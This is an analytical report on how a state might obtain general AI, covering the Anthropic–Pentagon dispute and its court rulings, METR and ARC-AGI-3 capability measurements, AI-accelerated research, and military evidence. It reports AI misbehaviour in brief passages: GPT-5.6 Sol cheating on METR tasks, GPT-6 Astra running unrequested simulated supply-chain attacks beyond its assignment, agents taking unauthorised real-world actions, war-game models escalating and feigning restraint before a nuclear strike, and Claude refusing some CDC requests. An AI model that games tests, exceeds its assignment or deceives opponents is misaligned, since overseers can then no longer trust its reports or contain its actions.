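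A programme could save time by starting with an open-weight model such as Nemotron, but it would then be adapting someone else's work. It could also hire a frontier developer to do the training, but then it would not be working alone. A programme that did everything itself might well produce a useful model, though probably one behind the best commercial models. To catch up and stay level, it would have to keep training new models at the commercial developers' pace, without their civilian customers to help pay for them.

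## How a state can obtain general AI by buying, compelling or building

A state that wants general AI can buy it from a developer, legally compel the developer to hand it over, or pay for its own programme. The US government already buys frontier models. In February 2026 it threatened to compel the developer Anthropic. Since 2024, a congressional advisory body has wanted a state programme like the Manhattan Project.

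| | Buying | Compelling | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state | A small share of what development costs | Little at first, then lawsuits and lost cooperation | Probably tens of billions of dollars, repeated as models age |
| Speed | Weeks, once contracts exist | Days to issue an order, perhaps months in court | Years |
| Control | Whatever the contract and the model's training allow | Strong over the copy handed over, weak over the next model | Strongest, if the programme keeps its staff |
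| Secrecy | The state can hide its uses of a model, but the company knows what it sold | Poor if the company resists | Possible for the research, hard for the data centres |

A government can also combine these routes, for example by negotiating a purchase while holding a legal threat in reserve. The Pentagon took roughly this approach with Anthropic.

### What "any lawful use" means

A developer can restrict a customer through the contract, software that monitors requests, and training, which shapes what the model will do. An "any lawful use" clause removes the restrictions in the contract, so only the law limits the customer. In his January 2026 strategy memorandum, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the clause.

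The clause changes little for most military work, since few developers object to logistics or translation. It matters where the law permits something that the developer does not. US agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, reasoning that the law allows it, and a capable model could combine such records into a file on almost anyone. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and although Pentagon policy restricts them, the Pentagon can change that policy. The clause also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide, and courts rarely review classified uses.

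Even with the clause in place, a model may refuse a request because of its training. The Pentagon has started to set conditions on model behaviour as well. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes contract language that gives a supplier 15 business days to respond when the Pentagon complains that a model's output breaks federal rules on accuracy and ideological neutrality.

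### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had accepted a good deal of military work. It obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and by January 2026 its terms for Pentagon users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts she set out.

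In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the company was describing the limits of its product. Its testing suggested that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic knew how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

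Pentagon officials argued that a supplier should not decide how an elected government uses its forces. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander might have had to call during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon's position and objects to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

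Anthropic's argument about reliability is strongest for current models, and would weaken if testing showed that a later model made fewer mistakes than people. Its argument about surveillance would become stronger as models improved. The Pentagon's argument about authority doesn't depend on how good the model is, but it relies on existing law being an adequate limit, which Anthropic denied in the case of surveillance.

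### The ultimatum of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy later gave an account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. By that account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

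Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

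The ban on all business with Anthropic went much further than the law allowed. A government lawyer retreated from it in court, and JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* concluded that the ban had no legal effect. A supply-chain designation can exclude a company's products from certain government systems and contracts, but it does not stop a contractor from using them in unrelated civilian work or entitle the state to the company's technology.

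### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
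| Position in early December 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The Pentagon's main evidence was a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that the military would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government was still arguing at the May hearing in Washington that Anthropic might "pull the plug", while other officials were working out how to use the company's new model, Mythos, against cyber threats.

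Anthropic answered that it had no way to do this. Once it delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see users' requests, and it cannot access, change or shut down the model. The government offered no evidence to the contrary in San Francisco. Its lawyers instead raised the danger that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged replacement.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She gave weight to an e-mail Michael sent the day after the designation, telling Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. She also cited the government's concession that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

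In April the appeals court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that in September the majority found that Anthropic's training of a model could constrain military operations even though the company had no access to the model after delivery. The majority also found that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

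Both courts considered incidents in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin considered the problem minor because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. The appeals court treated the refusals as evidence that Claude might refuse at a critical moment. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority relied on the chance of failure alone, whatever the developer's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA as also requiring malicious intent.

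The majority's reasoning could apply to any frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and none can guarantee how a model will behave in untested situations. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

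Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public by early December. Until the court decides, contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

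The two sides disagree about what is in dispute. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Lin, Anthropic insisted on only two limits by the end of the talks. Claude had already been used in Maven, a battlefield management system. Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

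### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence that it is capable of filling, and to put them ahead of its other business. He can also allocate scarce materials and facilities. Someone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The act also allows the government to demand information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them.

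Congress wrote the act with steel and aircraft parts in mind. It would clearly apply to a Pentagon order for a product that a company already sells. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its two limits was a product it did not sell. Federal regulations normally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that the software was identical and only the contract would change, or directed Anthropic to accept the order anyway. The Pentagon chose the designation instead, so no court has had to decide whether the act covers such an order.

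Taking over a company outright would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could authorize a takeover of an AI developer, but the government would have to compensate the owners. When it listed on the stock market in November 2026, Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion, about twice the Pentagon's annual budget.

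China's government has wider powers. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and many companies contain Communist Party committees. A Chinese developer would find it much harder to refuse an order publicly or defeat the state in court. Most other governments have no frontier developer within their borders to compel.

### Keeping a model up to date without its makers

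A state that obtained a model's weights could run the model for as long as it had suitable computers. It could also adapt the model cheaply, perhaps to make it refuse fewer requests or teach it military vocabulary. This may be enough for a single operation.

The model would still become outdated. Anthropic told the court that it cannot update Claude the way a company updates ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. To train a replacement, the state would need the training data and code, as well as the data centre and experienced researchers that any state programme would need. A court can't order researchers to stay in their jobs or have good ideas, although it can order a company to hand over files.

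Suppose a state seizes a model, and that every six months commercial developers double the length of task their models can complete. After two years, their models would complete tasks 16 times as long as the seized one could. A state that expected AI progress to stop soon would lose little by seizing a model. But if it expected general AI to be several generations of models away, it would gain much more from the developers' cooperation, which an attempted seizure could end.

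### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI before anyone else. This was the top recommendation in its annual list. The commission defined general AI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

The proposed programme was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The commission wanted long-term contracts and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies the highest priority rating available under the Defense Production Act. The state would therefore have bought from companies and compelled their suppliers, and would not have needed to train a model itself. Congress has not created the programme.

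The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. At its peak it employed around 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Even so, Soviet spies inside it sent detailed designs to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Secrecy would be harder for an AI project. Satellites can photograph a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, a thief could carry a model's weights on a few disks, and much of the relevant research is already public. The state could probably protect some new training methods, at least for a while.

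Only governments wanted atomic bombs, so the army could set all the requirements but had to pay the full cost. An AI programme closed to civilian customers would lose the revenue and the fault reports those customers provide. If it ran alongside commercial developers, it would also have to compete with them for chips and engineers.

The Manhattan Project analogy works best for scarce inputs. The project bought uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury because copper was in short supply. A government could secure electricity, land and advanced chips in much the same way, by paying early and requiring suppliers to fill its orders first. But most of the best chips come from factories in Taiwan, where an American priority order has no legal force.

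The bomb's designers also had a clear physical goal. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by 1941 British physicists had calculated that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a weapon. Engineers knew what they had to produce, though producing it was extremely difficult, and one test in July 1945 showed that it worked. Nobody has made a similar calculation for general AI. People define it in conflicting ways, and a project director could spend years improving a model without knowing whether the method could ever produce general AI.

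Contractors employed many of the Manhattan Project's experts. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors. The army didn't need to hire everyone itself, and a government building general AI wouldn't either. However, the physicists of 1942 were mostly academics with modest salaries, and many of them feared a German bomb. AI researchers can earn fortunes elsewhere, and some object to military work. A war might change their minds, but a government planning a project in peacetime cannot count on that.

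### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The closest thing to a state-run effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data on a single platform, then use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. Research subjects include fusion, new materials, biotechnology and chips.

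At present the mission is mainly a programme for using AI in science. General AI is not among its stated goals, and the order itself provided no new money. The mission depends on the private sector. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About ten weeks later, after Trump's ban, the department's nuclear security agency ordered Anthropic to stop work. The mission could still make a later state programme easier, since it gives government scientists computers and experience in training models.

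The Super Intelligence Force of October 2026 has the task of writing a report. It could recommend a state laboratory or new powers over developers, but its announced task does not include training a model or taking control of a company.

### Dependence on suppliers and power in the state

Only three of the companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks train frontier models. A state that depends on so few suppliers risks high prices, a sudden refusal or a shared technical fault. It also lets unelected executives influence how it fights. It can reduce these risks by keeping several models ready for use and testing each one itself. This works as long as the models are roughly equal, so that losing one sets the military back some months of work rather than depriving it of a capability it can't replace.

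A state that owned general AI would need fewer people's cooperation. In the past, a government that wanted to watch millions of citizens needed thousands of officials to read the files, and some of them might refuse or talk to a newspaper. A model trained to obey every order would do the reading without them. Private developers are an imperfect check because they have commercial interests and a competitor may accept what one of them refuses. OpenAI's agreement on the day of the ban showed how quickly a government can turn to another developer. Elected legislators could provide a better check by writing limits into law, which would bind the state no matter who built the model, including the state itself.

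With several comparable models on the market, buying gives the United States most of what it wants at the least risk to its citizens. But if one company moved far ahead of the others, the Pentagon could no longer replace that supplier, so officials would have the strongest reason to compel it. However, nobody outside the company would know how to improve the model they took.

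## How close present systems are to general AI and to military use

The frontier models of late 2026 can finish many well-defined programming tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more. They are much weaker at work that requires judgment, or seeing and handling things in the physical world. How close they are to general AI depends partly on how it is defined and partly on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Armed forces can already use these models for work that a person can check and redo. There is little evidence that the models are reliable when an enemy is trying to make them fail and a mistake would be fatal.

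Better models are not automatically trustworthy. A model could match skilled adults at most tasks and still fail once in every fifty attempts. That failure rate would be too high for the crew of an air-defence battery, even if an office could tolerate it.

### What time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

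1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its hundred-odd tasks, and records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task six times, using software tools.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model is usually several times faster. A model with that horizon still cannot do everything a professional does in a day. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people METR timed knew no more about the surrounding project than a new employee would. When METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the agents did substantially worse.

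METR estimated the 50% horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR (2026) calculated in January that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. They have grown faster since 2024, and later estimates of the doubling time are around four months.

Horizons are far shorter outside programming and mathematics. METR (2026) reported that horizons for tasks that involve reading a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. If that ratio still held, a 12-hour horizon in software would mean a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for screen work. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

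The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart makes some of the early progress look more impressive than it was, but not the more recent progress, which has been on tasks that take people more than half an hour.

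### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR ran short of difficult tasks. It considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks it was using in mid-2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May, had already reached that limit. When a model fails only a few tasks, each failure and even small choices in the analysis have a large effect on the result. A correction that METR (2026) explained in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

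Cheating, which means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, is a bigger problem. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard software (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but R&D World reports that the confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

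On 20 November METR published new results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these results as increasingly hard to obtain. METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did badly on the judgment tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

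A likely cause of this unevenness is that developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

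### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system learns something new. The system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of simple game-like environments by acting in them. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July.

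In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because the tests used different harnesses, the software that shows the model each situation and passes back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model retains during a long session.

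The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one better shows what a buyer could get from Astra if they can also run OpenAI's software. Memory was the weakest point of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025, and the gap between the two scores suggests that software around a model can partly make up for this. It is unclear whether this would work for remembering months on the job, as an employee does, because the test environments are small and self-contained. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation does not claim that Astra is general AI.

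### AI that does AI research

If AI can speed up AI research, past progress may be a poor guide to how soon general AI will arrive. Developers' figures suggest that this speed-up has started. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026. Using its own models, it also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In September OpenAI said that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that month that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours.

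The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason.

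The number is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is tentative. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI is best at.

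Outsiders cannot check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when one counts models that Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once without a lasting change of pace.

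Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to square with a doubling of progress, unless much of the work cannot be hurried. Suppose half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The whole project then speeds up by:

1 ÷ (½ + ½ × ¹⁄₁₂) ≈ 1.8

The staff may also have overestimated, since they were answering informal polls. If waiting were the limit, more AI help would soon stop making much difference. However, METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though its analysis of the bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic redacted.

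Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best-supported case against rapid acceleration. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that in real work it can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Anthropic has published no comparable data, so the two findings could both be true. Models may be improving twice as fast as before at checkable tasks but only slowly at the messy parts of a researcher's job.

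METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR does not claim that automated research has arrived.

### Short and long forecasts

Published forecasts differ by more than twenty years.

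| Forecaster | What is to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly within 12 to 18 months |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Futures, December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | General AI | 2047 |
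| Experts surveyed by the institute, spring 2026 | General AI | 2050 |

The institute's dates are medians that assume general AI arrives before 2100. Its experts gave that an 80% chance. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

The best indication of how much definitions matter comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website where similar groups of forecasters gave dates four years apart for two versions of general AI. The version expected later is more demanding in several ways, including a requirement that the system assemble a complicated model car. The institute's definition excludes physical work but requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in a single occupation could delay the date by years.

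Definitions cannot explain the whole gap. Superintelligence is harder to build than general AI under almost any definition, yet Turner thinks it could arrive about two decades before the institute's experts expect general AI. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that he thinks models are "already in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics but still fall short in common sense. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, connects another forecast for 2027 to a possible runaway loop in which AI speeds up research on AI. People who expect such a loop can accept every weakness in today's models and still forecast an early date, because they think improved AI will remove the weaknesses. Later forecasts come from people who expect a long series of separate problems, each needing years of human work.

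Neither group's record inspires much confidence. In April 2025, AI Futures published a scenario in which AI took over its own development in 2027. Eight months later it moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported, and in 2026 it shortened its forecasts again. On the other side, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A military planner would be unwise to rely on either 2027 or 2050. Anthropic's evidence makes dates before 2035 easier to believe than they were a year ago, but it comes from one company and mostly from tasks that a computer can mark.

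### Simulated attacks on networks

Cyber operations are the military task closest to what frontier models do best, since software can often confirm whether an attack worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well frontier models can attack simulated computer networks. In September 2026 it reported on its tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse turned off.

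OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested, simulated supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack corrupts software or a service that the real target relies on. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had completed such unrequested attacks in 6.3% of runs.

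These percentages count completed attacks, so the increase may mean that Astra was more skilled, more prone to go beyond its orders, or both. The attacks harmed nothing outside the simulation, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. But an armed force would probably want a version without those refusals, much like the one the institute tested.

For a commander, the result is encouraging about ability but worrying about control. States usually want a cyber attack to stay within limits. In 2017 Russian military hackers corrupted a Ukrainian accounting program, and the damage spread to companies around the world. An agent that picks its own route to a target could cause something similar without being ordered to. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer also took unauthorised actions against real computer systems.

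### Language models in war games

Planning and advice are harder to test than hacking because nobody can check a strategy by running it. Researchers use war games instead. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It had 30 actions available, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and its prompt described them in words without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and disclosed this only to the side whose action had changed.

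| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. But no model picked any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, about 7% of the time. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate in only a quarter of cases.

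Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. This is the most important result for anyone who might buy such a model, because a tester who had tried only scenarios without a deadline would have judged it safe.

Payne's games are weaker evidence of how the models would behave in a real crisis. Each percentage comes from about a dozen games, and only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and a model that plays that role well will take risks. No people played the same games for comparison, and developers have since released stronger models.

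Payne cites earlier work that did include people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put language models and national-security experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the description of the situation strongly affected the models' behaviour. Rivera and colleagues (2024) also found that several models tended to escalate. The models in these two studies are even older than Payne's, but all three studies, which had different designs, suggest that language models lean towards escalation. This is a good reason not to let a language model choose between escalation and restraint, but a weaker reason not to use one to list options that a planner has overlooked.

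### Evidence from the war with Iran

The most important public evidence from combat comes from the 2026 war with Iran, and it mainly concerns speed. The figure of more than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours doesn't show how many were correct, how many the software found first, or how many the staff would have found without it. The strike on the school in Minab shows that human approval does not catch every error in the data.

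The war tested AI as an assistant to a large staff with good communications, and it provided almost no public evidence about a general system that acts on its own.

In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, whether the department's rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up. He said the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what the military had learned in Iran, The Cipher Brief reported. One of his examples was a machine that could search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz by itself. That is a reasonable use of autonomy because it keeps sailors away from mines, but it requires a good narrow system and hardly requires general AI.

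### Errors that accumulate

Many military tasks are chains of steps. To plan a resupply flight, an agent has to read the request, find the cargo, check the weather, choose an aircraft and so on. If every step has the same chance of success *p* and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is *p*ⁿ. For ten steps:

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a ten-step plan about 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the same plan about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step plan only about 37% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

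Error correction changes the result a lot. Suppose a check after each step catches a share *c* of the mistakes, and the agent then gets one more try with the same chance of success. The chance of getting a step right rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*. The table gives the chance of completing all ten steps.

| Mistakes the check catches | 80% success per try | 99% success per try |
|---|---|---|
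| None | 11% | 90% |
| Half | 28% | 95% |
| Nine in ten | 56% | 99% |
| All | 66% | 99.9% |

With a perfect check and unlimited tries, even the weaker agent would always finish eventually. This helps explain why models do so well at programming, where an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. METR's longer tasks typically involve this kind of repeated repair, so its time horizons already include the benefit.

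Real failures are not independent, however. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Long chains can therefore be more reliable than the formula implies. If an agent fails every step in one mission out of five and no step in the other four, it still succeeds at 80% of steps on average, but it completes 80% of its missions instead of the 11% the formula gives. However, retrying does not help in the missions where it fails.

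War also leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes. A planner can correct a loading list before the aircraft leaves, but nobody can undo a strike after the bomb lands. A bad step may go unnoticed because the report that would reveal it arrives late or comes from the same faulty source.

### Enemies who deceive the system

Most civilian users want a model to succeed, whereas an enemy will study it to make it fail. A heated dummy tank can look real to an infrared camera. Human observers fall for tricks like this too, but they don't all fall for the same ones. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy may fool them all until the developer fixes the weakness. The models' poor results on visual tasks suggest that many such tricks exist.

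An enemy can deceive a model's planning as well as its sensors. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 built a record of restraint over 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th and final turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack based on that record. In another game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the restraint hid a coming nuclear strike, but it still forecast something milder. Skill at recognising patterns can become a weakness when the enemy controls the pattern, for human generals as well as for AI.

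### Too little data from combat

Developers trained language models on an enormous supply of text, and millions of users now show them where the models fail. Combat provides no comparable supply of data or feedback, because wars between modern armies are rare and governments keep many of the records secret. The records also contain only what sensors detected, and they can become outdated because an army that loses to one tactic will change its own.

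Even a complete record of a successful attack would not show whether fewer people would have died under a different plan, so reinforcement learning has no clear score to work with. Simulations can supply millions of practice battles, as they did for the program that beat an F-16 pilot in DARPA's simulated dogfight in 2020. But they work best where engineers know the physics, as in flight, and nobody has an equally good model of how an enemy's government will react to a blockade.

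### Power and communications in the field

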